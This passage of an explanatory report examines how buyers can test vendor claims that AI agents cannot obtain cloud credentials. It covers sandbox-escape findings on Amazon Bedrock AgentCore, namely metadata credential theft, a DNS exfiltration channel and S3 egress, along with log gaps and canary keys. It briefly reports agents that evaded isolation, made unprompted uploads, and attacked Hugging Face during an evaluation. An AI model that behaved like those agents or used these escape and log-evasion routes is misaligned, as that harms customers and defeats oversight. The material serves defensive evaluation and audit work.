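After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say that the rate is probably below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such series would be clean. This is modest assurance for a credential, because a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could have nearly ten exposures daily and still be within the bound. Smaller tests establish very little. Pirch and colleagues gave up on an attack after three failed trials, a result compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt.

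The calculation requires the tested sessions to be a random sample of the sessions the buyer cares about, and repeating one test 300 times doesn't produce such a sample. If a firewall rule blocks the metadata service, it will normally block it every time, so the second attempt adds little to the first. Repetition is useful for things that vary, such as the model's choices or the moment when a tool receives a token. Even then, 300 runs on a GitLab runner with a working sandbox provide no evidence about a runner without one.

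The formula does not apply to hand-picked probes either. It would give an upper bound of 35% for seven clean probes like Khan's and about 1% for the 280 attacks that Fokou's strictest configuration blocked. Neither is a valid upper bound for future attacks, because nobody drew the probes at random from the ways an agent might obtain a credential. The strength of the evidence depends on which routes the probes cover and whether each probe would have detected a failure, since seven well-chosen probes could cover every important route while 280 others miss the one that is open.

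A determined adversary also breaks the assumptions by choosing the route and trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. The attacker's choice of circumstances can also change the success rate greatly.

InsiderLLM describes a case from the AI company Cohere in which an open model from Alibaba, running in a test sandbox, tried without any instruction to upload a short piece of text to an Alibaba Cloud address. The sandbox had no route out, so the upload failed. Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and a tester would need about 300,000 calls without an attempt to show that the rate is that low. But when Cohere gave the model the beginning of a download command to complete, a small change to the command raised the share of completions with suspicious addresses from 0.5% to 23%. A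 low average over ordinary work can therefore hide a much higher rate in particular situations, which an attacker may be able to create.

### Why the tester should include a capable agent

A fixed script tries only what its author thought of, but an agent can read an error message, form a theory about the system, and try something else. Azure SRE Agent did this when it rebuilt a login procedure after its token expired. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

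A serious test should therefore also give an agent an explicit goal, such as obtaining a planted dummy key, along with permission and plenty of time to try. The agent should be at least as capable as the one in the product, and preferably more capable, since vendors often upgrade their models without changing the sandbox. The vendor is in the best position to run this test because it can switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse. An outside tester needs the vendor's permission to try to break out of a hosted service.

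Such a test also needs its own containment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, so a tester can't assume an agent will stay within the exercise. The test account should contain no real credentials and have no access to production systems. A canary credential, a planted key whose use raises an alarm, can show that the agent obtained and used a key even if the agent doesn't report it.

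If a capable agent fails after a long search, that is much stronger evidence than a clean run of a short script, because the agent would have caught more of the possible problems. That evidence also goes out of date sooner. Pluto's sample code from April used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might find a route that Pluto's researchers and that model both missed, even if Anthropic had changed nothing in the sandbox.

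## How one vendor's claim changed after outside tests: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A test result can also go out of date when the vendor changes the product or its description. AWS changed both for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running customers' agents, after researchers from three security companies tested it in 2025. The researchers published AWS's replies with their findings, so outsiders can compare the claim with the product's behaviour on several dates.

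### What AWS promised at launch

AWS released a preview of AgentCore on 16 July 2025 and the full service on 13 October, as Gebala (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*. One component, the Code Interpreter, runs code that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Each session runs in its own microVM, and the customer can assign an execution role. At first, customers could choose either public network mode, with full internet access, or sandbox mode, which was supposed to have none. AWS later added VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls.

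AWS used the phrase "complete isolation" in *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025) to mean isolation from other workloads and from the rest of AWS's infrastructure. But its developer guide described sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external network access". Neither text addressed whether code in the sandbox could obtain the execution role's credentials.

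The launch post mentioned that the sandbox could run AWS's command-line client, so a careful reader would have known that the code could act under some AWS identity. But the reader could not have known whether the code could read that identity's keys, because the same commands would have worked if a broker outside the microVM signed the requests.

### Sonrai finds the role's credentials

Nigel Sood, a researcher at the cloud security company Sonrai Security, answered that question in September 2025, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. In Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, he explains that sandboxed code could use S3, Amazon's file storage service, through its ordinary web interface. This suggested that the code could access the role's credentials, and he found that it could fetch them from the metadata service.

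Sood's first attempts failed with a "403 Forbidden" error, which a less persistent tester might have taken to mean that the route was closed. The error came from a filter that rejected submitted code containing certain text. The metadata service itself was open, and Sood found the filter easy to avoid.

Blocking network access did not keep the credentials inside the sandbox either, because the Code Interpreter returns each command's output to the caller. Sood extracted the keys this way and used them to call an AWS service that the sandbox could not reach. Anyone who could run code in the interpreter could therefore use all of its role's permissions, including those that could not be used from inside the sandbox.

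AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It also published a new page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, warning that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". They are accessible in every network mode. AWS advises customers to give the role only the permissions the code needs, and no more than the people who can invoke it already have.

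A vendor that builds its agent on the Code Interpreter and assigns a role therefore cannot truthfully claim that the agent's code has no access to cloud credentials, only that those credentials permit very little.

### Name lookups leave the sandbox

Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust found that the network isolation still let sandboxed code look up domain names through the domain name system (DNS), which translates them into addresses. A lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data in the requested names and send instructions back in the replies.

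In McQuade's first test, the connection appeared to fail inside the sandbox, but his own server outside it recorded the lookup. Someone who checked only the sandbox's output would have concluded that the isolation worked. After AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, McQuade controlled the sandbox remotely and used its role to read files he had planted in S3, including fake API keys.

BeyondTrust (2026) gives this timeline:

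| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | McQuade reports the lookups to AWS, with an initial severity score of 8.1 out of 10 |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces the result |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces the full demonstration |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a better one |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
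| 30 December | AWS scores the issue at 7.5 and gives McQuade a $100 gift card |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the channel |

The public AWS statement that BeyondTrust reproduces does not mention the withdrawn fix. AWS says there that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed name lookups to use S3. This explains why the sandbox had to look up S3's address, but not why it could look up any name on the internet. The April fix kept S3 working, so S3 did not need the wider access.

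Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same channel and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the withdrawal. Unit 42 argues that the open lookups and the readable credentials were worse together. Customers who trusted the sandbox often gave it powerful roles they would never have attached to an interpreter with internet access.

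AWS's starter toolkit made this mistake easier. According to BeyondTrust, its default role could read every S3 bucket and every secret in the account's secrets store. Unit 42 reports in a second article that an agent with the toolkit's default permissions could also read other agents' memories and run code in any of the account's interpreters. AWS responded that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

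Unit 42 also found that the microVM's metadata service supplied a signed link for uploading logs to AWS-owned storage. AWS had not documented the link, but confirmed that it was intentional and worked for only one location. The risk seems small, but code in the sandbox could obtain a credential for the vendor's infrastructure as well as the customer's.

### What the stricter metadata default changed

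On 14 February 2026, AWS changed AgentCore's default settings to favour the newer version of the metadata service, which requires a session token. The older version exposed AgentCore Runtime, the component that hosts the agent, to attacks through a common web flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address of their choice. An outsider could have used such a flaw to obtain the agent's credentials without running code in the microVM. The token makes this attack much harder.

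New agents now accept only the newer version, and customers can require it on older agents with a setting that AWS documents under *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. The Code Interpreter's default appears to depend on the account's history. Interpreters accept only the newer version in accounts that had never used AgentCore's microVMs before 14 February, and accept both versions in other accounts. Two customers could therefore run the same test on the same day and get different results.

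The change does little to keep credentials from the agent, because code running in the microVM can itself request the session token. Unit 42 makes the same point about the Code Interpreter, which is designed to run arbitrary code. A vendor that cites the stricter default as proof that its agent cannot obtain credentials has misunderstood what the default does.

### Isolation between customers and isolation from a role

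AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that an agent's code cannot leave its microVM or access another customer's workload, but that the same code can obtain the execution role's credentials. These statements are compatible because the role belongs to the customer whose agent is running, so reading its credentials does not cross a boundary between customers.

The outside research doesn't contradict the claim about other customers. None of the three teams reports reaching another customer's workload, and BeyondTrust praises AWS for using full virtual machines. But this is weak support, because none of them describes a serious attempt to break out of the microVM.

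A buyer asking about infrastructure credentials mostly needs to know about the agent's own role. AWS assigns this part to the customer, who is responsible for permissions, the commands that run in each session, and preventing prompt injection.

In a later post, BeyondTrust describes an AgentCore function that runs a command directly in the Runtime microVM, as administrator, without involving the model. Someone with permission to call that function can obtain the role's credentials even if the model would have refused to provide them.

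### Later tests of the fix

Gebala, an independent cloud specialist, ran the same tests in all three network modes on 26 April 2026, in AWS's Frankfurt region. In sandbox mode, lookups of outside domain names now failed. AWS service names still resolved, but of the four services he tried, only S3 accepted a connection. The older version of the metadata service returned an error while the newer version still responded, so a tester who tried only the older one could have wrongly concluded that the role's credentials were out of reach.

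AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who needed "complete network isolation", but in that mode Gebala's interpreter could still look up outside domain names, even though its private network had no route to the internet. The lookups went through AWS's own DNS service, which resolves any domain by default. Customers who followed the recommendation without adding a DNS filter were therefore more exposed to this channel than those who stayed in sandbox mode.

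Gebala then added AWS's DNS filter and repeated the test. Outside lookups failed, while AWS's names still resolved. This is good evidence that the filter works, because outside lookups had succeeded without it and nothing else had changed. But the test covered only one account in one region on one day, and Gebala measured only the lookups without trying to send data through them.

His account of the history is less reliable. He suggests that Unit 42 may have described public mode under an older name. That is unlikely, because Unit 42 found that the sandbox blocked direct connections, which public mode allows. He also believes AWS had tightened sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but a test on 26 April cannot show that, and BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April.

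In Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, Sood confirmed the DNS fix but found another way out of the sandbox. The sandbox could exchange data with S3 storage belonging to any organisation, and he used this to control an interpreter remotely. Gebala had suspected a similar problem and recommended limiting the role's permissions. Sood found that an interpreter could use outside storage without a role, so tighter permissions reduce what an attacker can steal but do not close the channel. Customers can close it by using VPC mode and restricting which storage the interpreter can contact.

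Sood does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents the access to S3 and cannot know which storage each customer needs. But that access means sandbox mode still lacks the complete isolation AWS originally described.

### How the documentation changed

| Date | AWS's description of sandbox mode | Behaviour that testers observed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Complete isolation, with no external network access | S3 and lookups of outside names worked |
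| March 2026 | Limited external access, including S3 and name lookups | No change until 15 April |
| May 2026 | Limited access to AWS services, with S3 as the only example | S3 worked and outside lookups failed (tested in April) |

VPNCentral recorded the March wording, and the May wording comes from AWS's *Resource management*. In March, AWS corrected its earlier claim without changing the product, but the May description followed a change to the product. A customer comparing only the texts could not have distinguished the two cases. A revised description is therefore a good reason to test again, but poor evidence of what the vendor changed. By July, AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* described the sandbox option only as having "limited external network access", which is accurate but does not specify which destinations are open.

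AWS also rewrote its description of a newer product, runtime instances. Tarre (2026, *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*) reports that runtime instances let several agents share sessions lasting up to 14 days. They run on virtual machines in the customer's own account. On 30 August 2026, AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* stated that code on an instance could read "the credentials available to it". This was almost circular, because AWS did not specify which credentials those were.

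By 20 November, AWS had made explicit its warning that any code on an instance, including another agent, can read the execution role credentials of every agent there. If an agent that only reads logs shares an instance with one that can delete servers, the log reader can obtain the credentials to delete servers. A buyer who reviewed only the log reader's role would have missed this risk.

The product probably had not changed in this respect. The August version already warned that agents on the same instance were not isolated and had to trust one another, so the November text seems to spell out a consequence of the same design. Even so, a customer who had approved a shared instance based on the August wording would have needed to reconsider less than three months later.

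The November version also introduced a privileged mode, in which an agent can read every credential on its instance and stop the software that collects its logs. AWS allows only one agent per privileged session, but the session stays privileged until it ends, even if the customer changes the setting back. The setting could therefore show standard mode while an agent in an older session still has full control of its instance.

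### Misleading claim or documented design

AWS's original claim about the network was false. AWS had reproduced the lookups by 4 September 2025, but on 23 December it was still only planning to correct the description. Its severity score of 7.5 is hard to reconcile with its position that the service was working as expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March that AWS considered the lookups intended functionality, but AWS blocked them a month later.

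AWS has a much better defence on the credentials. Customers choose the execution role, and AWS did not promise in the launch post or the description of sandbox mode that code could not obtain the role's keys. Dividing responsibility between AWS and its customers is reasonable, but customers can only do their part if they know about the risk, and AWS published its explicit warning only after Sood's report. AWS therefore designed the access to credentials deliberately but explained it too late, and customers who had read "complete isolation" had some excuse for misunderstanding it. The current warning is more useful to a buyer than Microsoft's "structurally impossible", because it names the credentials and states who can obtain them.

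Outside pressure probably contributed to the fix. AWS had known about the lookups for more than six months when BeyondTrust published, and closed the channel 30 days later. But AWS had said in November that it was working on a more robust solution, so it may already have been developing the fix.

### How long a test result lasts

The DNS channel was open in September 2025, presumably closed for part of November, and open again until April 2026. A tester could have correctly found it closed in early November, but that finding could have been out of date by the end of the month. Findings that the channel is open can also go out of date. BeyondTrust updated the top of its article to state that the channel was closed, but the questions and answers at the bottom still state that AWS has not patched it.

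The finding about the role's credentials has remained true for much longer because AWS treats that access as part of how the service works. But a vendor may not keep behavior it calls intended, as AWS's reversal on the lookups shows.

A test result for a service like this needs a date, a configuration and, if the vendor publishes one, a version. For the Code Interpreter, the configuration includes at least the region, network mode, metadata settings, any DNS filter and the role's permissions. Customers can check AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for changes that call for a new test, but they would also need to keep dated copies of the security pages to notice a change in wording.

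Buyers also need to confirm that the tested configuration is the one in use. An experimental deployment library from AWS creates interpreters in public mode unless the developer chooses another mode, so a clean test result from sandbox mode may not apply to a product built with that library. Gebala also found that the AWS function for listing interpreters leaves out the built-in one, so a vendor that checks every interpreter on the list could still miss the one its agent uses.

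## What logs can and cannot show

Unlike a single test, logs can cover every session, and they come from the buyer's real configuration. But they record only events, so they cannot fully support a claim that an agent cannot obtain credentials, which also covers situations that never occurred.

### Four records and their writers

An agent's work can leave traces in up to four records:

| Record | Writer | Contents | Who could alter it |
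|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | The harness | Messages, tool calls and results | The vendor, or an agent that can write to the harness's disk |
| Broker's request log | The broker | Destinations, credentials used, refusals | Whoever runs the broker |
| Cloud audit log | The cloud provider | Calls the provider received and the identity behind each | Administrators of the cloud account, within limits |
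| Kubernetes audit log | The cluster's API server, which receives all requests to it | Requests and the identity behind each | Administrators of the cluster |

Session logs are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the hardest to check. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. They also found gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so they used no credentials, but the records gave no sign that anything was missing.

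CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, is harder to tamper with. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, signed hashes show whether anyone changed or deleted a log file after delivery. AWS also keeps a 90-day event history, which stays the same even if an administrator changes what CloudTrail delivers. But if the credentials belong to the vendor's own cloud account, the customer normally sees none of this.

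Default settings leave gaps in both the CloudTrail and Kubernetes audit logs. CloudTrail leaves out "data events", such as reading a file in S3, so a thief who only downloads files may not appear in it. A Kubernetes cluster records no audit events until an administrator supplies a policy, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. A cluster that sends its audit log to another service drops events by default when they arrive faster than it can send them.

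### Why a clean log is compatible with a readable key

Logs can show that someone used a credential, but they cannot prove that the agent was unable to read it. Code that reads a kubeconfig from disk sends no request to the cloud or the cluster, so their logs would not record the read. The session log would show the command `cat ~/.kube/config`, but if a script read the file, the log might show only the script's name.

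Fetching a key over the network can also go unlogged. AWS's *Flow log limitations* explains that its network logs leave out traffic to the metadata service. They also leave out lookups sent to AWS's own DNS server, the channel Gebala found open in AgentCore's VPC mode.

A clean log does not rule out that a key sat unused in the sandbox all year, or that the agent copied one for someone to use next month. If the copied key expired after an hour and a complete audit log shows no unexplained use in that hour, the copy is no longer a danger. A copy of a fixed key can remain a danger because the key does not expire on its own.

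Assay's *Coding-Agent Governance* describes a tool that runs a coding agent and independently records its file operations, the programs it starts and its connection attempts. This record could show that an agent opened a kubeconfig. If it shows no such access, the agent may still have been able to open the file.

Logs are better suited to claims about what an agent did than to claims about what it cannot do. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim must specify its policy, its period, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "Every AWS call under this role in March went through the broker" could meet that standard. This claim is weaker than "the agent cannot obtain a key", but a customer can check it if there is also evidence that the records are complete.

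### Canary credentials

A canary credential has no legitimate use, so any use of it deserves an explanation. On AWS, a customer could set one up as follows:

1. Create a user with no permissions and issue it an access key.
2. Store the key where the vendor says the agent can't read it, under a realistic name.
3. Set an alert for any CloudTrail event under that user's name. The key's identifier is less reliable, because AWS sometimes leaves it out.
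4. Use the key once to confirm that the alert works.
5. If the alert fires later, compare the event's time and source address with the agent's sessions, and revoke the key.

The location of a planted key determines what its alarm can show. The agent can read a key planted inside the sandbox by design, so an alarm suggests only that the agent, or someone who hijacked it, uses keys it finds. A key planted in the host's home directory, or in a vault entry that no task needs, tests the isolation. If that key was stored nowhere else and nobody else could read it, an alarm contradicts the vendor's claim that the agent cannot reach infrastructure credentials.

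An alarm from a decoy key proves that someone or something used the key, but the customer still has to find out who or what. A developer might have tried it, or a security scanner might have tested whether it works. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on realistic decoys, therefore goes too far in calling any interaction with one an unambiguous policy violation. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that a decoy can still raise an alarm after a theft nobody noticed.

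The absence of an alert from a decoy key, or canary, proves much less than an alert does. The agent may have read the key without using it, or a thief may have recognised it as a decoy. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers an attacker who sees m real keys and k canaries, can't tell them apart and picks one at random. The chance of picking a canary is k/(m + k), so three canaries beside one real key give a 75% chance. That chance is much lower if something identifies the real key, as a kubeconfig's current context might. Realistic decoys are harder to spot. In *PHANTOM*'s tests, simulated scanners flagged 39.1% of decoys made from a template but only 13% of those tailored to an organisation.

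The absence of an alarm from a canary key can be very weak evidence that an agent lacks access. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent can read the location where the canary key is stored, and that an agent with access would use the key one time in ten. If no alarm sounds, the buyer's estimate should fall only to about 28%.

### Finding a call the broker did not make

Matching two records with different writers can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose an agent investigates a failing service on AWS through a broker, which signs requests with temporary keys for a role called `agent-reader`. Somebody has also attached this role, by mistake, to the machine that runs the sandbox. The records of one session might look like this:

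| Time | Session log | Broker's log | CloudTrail events for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | `aws ec2 describe-instances` | Signed a request to EC2 | `DescribeInstances` from the broker's address |
| 10:04 | `aws rds describe-db-instances` | Signed a request to RDS | `DescribeDBInstances` from the broker's address |
| 10:07 | `python check.py` | No entry | `ListRoles` from another address |

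The customer looks for a broker entry that matches each CloudTrail event. The first two events have one, but the third does not, and its address suggests that the request bypassed the broker.

According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, an event can also include an `ec2RoleDelivery` field, which shows that the keys came from the metadata service and which version of the service supplied them. If the third event has this field and the broker gets its keys another way, some code on the sandbox's machine probably fetched them. The script is the most likely source, but other software on the machine could have made the call, so the customer should test whether code inside the sandbox can reach the metadata service.

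The customer should also look for commands in the session log that have no matching CloudTrail event. Many will have an innocent explanation. For example, the command may have failed before it sent anything, or it may have produced a data event that CloudTrail wasn't set to record.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way matching on coding agents by comparing each harness's record with a separate ledger of model traffic, processes and file changes. In 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, matching found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. On an earlier set of runs, people who read the records without the ledger caught 37% of alterations by majority vote. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so matching may work less well for infrastructure agents that run for hours.

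### When agents share an identity

Suppose 20 agents use `agent-reader` through the same broker, under the same session name. CloudTrail shows a `ListRoles` call from the broker's address that does not appear in one agent's session log. Any of the other 19 could have made the call, and a customer who has only that agent's session log cannot tell whether one of them did.

The broker's full log would still show whether the call went through the broker, and could identify the agent if the broker recorded it. But if engineers and scripts also use the role directly, a call missing from that log could be theirs, so matching calls against the log can no longer show that an agent bypassed the broker. Zhao describes a similar case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains three. A person could have used the same account, so the records do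 not establish who sent the fourth.

AWS administrators can require a session name or a source identity, which names the original user, whenever someone takes on a role. Matching log entries to agent sessions requires a different value for each session. Microsoft says the session name in Azure SRE Agent's new connection to AWS is "stable per agent, not per investigation", so a customer can distinguish two agents but not two simultaneous investigations by the same agent.

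### Records that a third party can check

Some systems protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 100 tests that each removed the middle entry from a ten-entry log, and the check detected every removal. The paper did not test removing entries from the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain and can be detected only if someone else has kept the latest fingerprint.

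A hash chain also can't stop its writer from recording false or incomplete entries. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out replies or invent sentences in 28 runs, and its hash chain verified every time.

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, tries to solve this by moving the record out of the agent's reach. Tracekit Box is open-source software that runs each job in a microVM with no network card. Everything that leaves has to pass through a program on the host, which asks a separate signing service to approve and record it. The signed record covers:

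- each command that the host starts in the microVM, before it runs
- each outgoing connection that the signing service approves or refuses, before it opens
- each use of a brokered secret, by name and destination but never by value
- each changed file, before the host accepts it

At the end of a job, the operator exports the records as a bundle that anyone can check offline with the accompanying trust file. The records have consecutive numbers and form a hash chain, so deleting one would leave a gap and break the chain. Every completed run ends with a closing record, which would be missing if someone cut off the end. The signing service signs a checkpoint of its whole log, and the checker confirms that the run's first and last records are in it. If the software cannot save an essential record, it stops the microVM and tries to record the loss.

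In October 2026, the software passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including checks that it refused a request to the metadata service and kept a real key out of the microVM. A published demonstration contains 102 signed records, 46 of which are decisions about 7 commands and 39 connections. Ghosh says a person ran the demonstration's commands by hand, and that no study has yet put a capable agent inside the microVM and told it to escape.

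Automated testing with malformed input found nine faults, all since fixed. One could have let a request carry a real secret to an unapproved site while the record, with a valid signature, listed only the approved one.

A valid bundle does not prove that its records are genuine. In all the published examples, the signing service ran under the same user account as the rest of the software, so any process of that user on the host could have forged records. A separate account and an outside witness would make forgery harder. The bundle also cannot prove that the job ran in Tracekit Box. Hardware attestation is meant to address this kind of gap.

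The record does not cover what happens inside the microVM either. A script that runs a hundred commands appears as one entry, and a script that reads a password from a project file may leave no other trace. Tracekit Box leaves common credential files out of the microVM but copies in the rest of the project, including any password in an ordinary source file. The signed record is therefore good evidence of what left the microVM, but much weaker evidence that the microVM contained no secrets.

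### What GitLab and Microsoft give customers

GitLab has a beta report that lists agent sessions with their project, start time and number of events. According to GitLab's *AI audit event report*, the owner of a top-level group can open a session to see its events in order and who or what each one involved. This helps a customer find a session to investigate, but checking a credential claim also requires the job log, which shows whether the sandbox started.

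Azure SRE Agent gives customers more records to match. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent sends to a monitoring resource created alongside it in Azure. They include each tool call's input and output, the Azure commands the agent ran, and people's approvals. Identifiers link events from the same request. Microsoft also records the method, address, duration and result of each outbound call, similar to a broker's request log.

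The logged output can contain passwords, so customers need to restrict who can read the log and include it in any search for leaked secrets.

Each vendor's own software writes these records, and neither vendor describes signing them. When Azure SRE Agent works in AWS, the customer can compare Microsoft's record with Amazon's CloudTrail log. When it works in Azure, Microsoft writes both the agent's record and the cloud's audit log, so relying on a match between them requires more trust in Microsoft.

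## Independent audits, certificates and contractual promises

Customers who can't inspect a vendor's systems can look for a report from an independent auditor who has inspected them. The best-known kind is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, the settings and routines it uses to manage risk. A SOC 2 report supports a claim that an agent can't reach infrastructure credentials only if the auditor examined the environment where the agent runs code. The SOC 2 rules don't specifically require auditors to examine that environment.

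### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 reports. The vendor's management first describes the system that the auditor will examine. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), this description must meet nine criteria, which include disclosing the vendor's principal commitments to customers and certain system incidents.

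Management also chooses which of five categories the examination covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Each category has general criteria, and management lists the controls it uses to meet them. The auditor then judges the description against one set of criteria and the controls against another, according to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

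A Type 1 report covers the vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. A Type 1 report can therefore show at most that the vendor's isolation controls were suitably designed on that date.

Auditors test many controls by sampling. If managers must approve each employee's access, the auditor might pick 25 approvals and check each for a signature. If 25 randomly chosen approvals have no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 11%, by the formula for clean runs. Auditors often test an automated control only once or a few times, because software should behave the same way every time. This is reasonable if one template creates every sandbox and nobody changes it. It would be a poor test of GitLab's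 runners, because the sandbox may start on one machine and not on another.

The auditor's final opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. It can be favourable even if some tests found exceptions (cases where a control didn't work). Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", so a vendor that calls itself "SOC 2 compliant" is using its own label.

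### Where the sandbox should appear

The system description in a SOC 2 report defines what the examination covers. TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* quotes the AICPA's rule that the criteria can apply to a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information. A vendor can therefore have a valid report that covers its billing platform but not its agents. A reader should check that the description names the sandbox service, as well as the broker and the harness if they run separately.

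The next thing to check is the list of subservice organisations, the subcontractors that the system depends on. A vendor can "carve out" a subcontractor, leaving its controls outside the examination. This is common enough that the AICPA has a model report for it, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. Carving out a large cloud provider is usually sensible because the provider has its own auditor.

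But a carve-out can leave a gap between two reports. Suppose a vendor runs its agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and carves out AWS. AWS makes its customers, in this case the vendor, responsible for the execution role's permissions. If the vendor's list of controls also omits the role, neither auditor has examined it, even though both reports can be accurate.

The vendor can also pass responsibility to the buyer. The description lists complementary user entity controls, which are steps the vendor assumes its customers take, such as "customers configure agent permissions appropriately". If a vendor's claim of isolation depends on the buyer choosing the right network mode or login method, the auditor's report should make that clear in this list.

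The final place is the table of tests in a Type 2 report, which describes how the auditor tested each control. If the auditor only "inquired of management" whether sandboxes contain credentials, the result repeats the vendor's claim. Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry. "Inspected the sandbox template" describes a better test, and a search that the auditor ran in a working sandbox would be better still. Some auditors' reports also end with other information from management that the opinion doesn't cover, so a paragraph there about secure agents has no more weight than it would on the vendor's website.

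### A clean report on the wrong system

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that investigates outages. It sends a buyer a Type 2 report on security for January to June 2026, with a favourable opinion and no exceptions. The tests include these:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log in to production with a second factor | Inspected the login settings | No exceptions |
| A manager approves each employee's access | Inspected 25 approvals | No exceptions |
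| Staff lose access within a day of leaving | Inspected 10 departures | No exceptions |
| Managers review staff access every quarter | Inspected both reviews | No exceptions |

The system description covers the vendor's web application, its customer database and its staff accounts. It mentions the agent once, as a feature of the application. The agent's sandboxes run in a separate cloud account. The software that starts them there copies a cloud key into an environment variable, which any command the agent runs can read.

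The auditor's examination provides no evidence about the agent, which isn't an employee, doesn't log in with a second factor and doesn't appear in the quarterly reviews. The report is entirely accurate, but it covers employees' access, which the vendor controls well and the auditor tested properly.

An auditor can apply the criteria without noticing the gap. The most relevant one, CC6.1, requires a company to control access to its protected information, and a company can meet much of it with staff controls. The AICPA adds "points of focus" to help companies apply the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the revised points encourage companies to consider all relevant infrastructure and every type of access, including service accounts. An agent's execution role is one of these types of access. But the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023)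 stresses that points of focus are considerations, not criteria, so a company can meet CC6.1 without addressing each one.

The report would be useful if the vendor had listed a control such as "sandboxes contain no infrastructure credentials and cannot obtain the execution role's keys". The auditor could then inspect the template, the role and the metadata settings, and search a sample of sandboxes during tool calls. Even then, the result would cover only January to June. For later months, vendors often provide a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor examines that letter, and the relevant settings can change quickly. AWS, for example, changed AgentCore's metadata defaults and closed its DNS channel within about two months.

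### Certificates, penetration tests and AIUC-1

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". The standard's list of 93 reference controls covers privileged access and the handling of passwords and keys, but a company can exclude a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate is usually a page or two long and lists no test results. The statement of applicability and the certificate's scope are more useful for evaluating claims about an agent.

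ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies the same approach to AI. Its topics include risk and impact assessments, data, testing and event logs across an AI system's life. Although the standard is specific to AI, a company could meet it with a careful process for assessing a model's effects on people while its sandboxes still contained cloud keys.

Penetration testers can test the claim directly, because they try to break into the system. No single standard sets what they must try, and whoever commissions the test agrees the scope with them in advance. Testers who attack only the vendor's public website will never run a command in a sandbox. BeyondTrust's and Sonrai Security's findings on AgentCore came from researchers who could already run code inside it, and a penetration test of an agent needs to start with the same access. Vendors often share only a summary letter, which may not show whether the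 testers had that access.

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* lists nine security requirements, numbered B001 to B009, including testing against adversarial attacks, preventing unauthorised agent actions, and enforcing access privileges. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* by BSI, a British standards and certification body, the scheme combines adversarial testing with an audit of operational controls, which BSI carries out.

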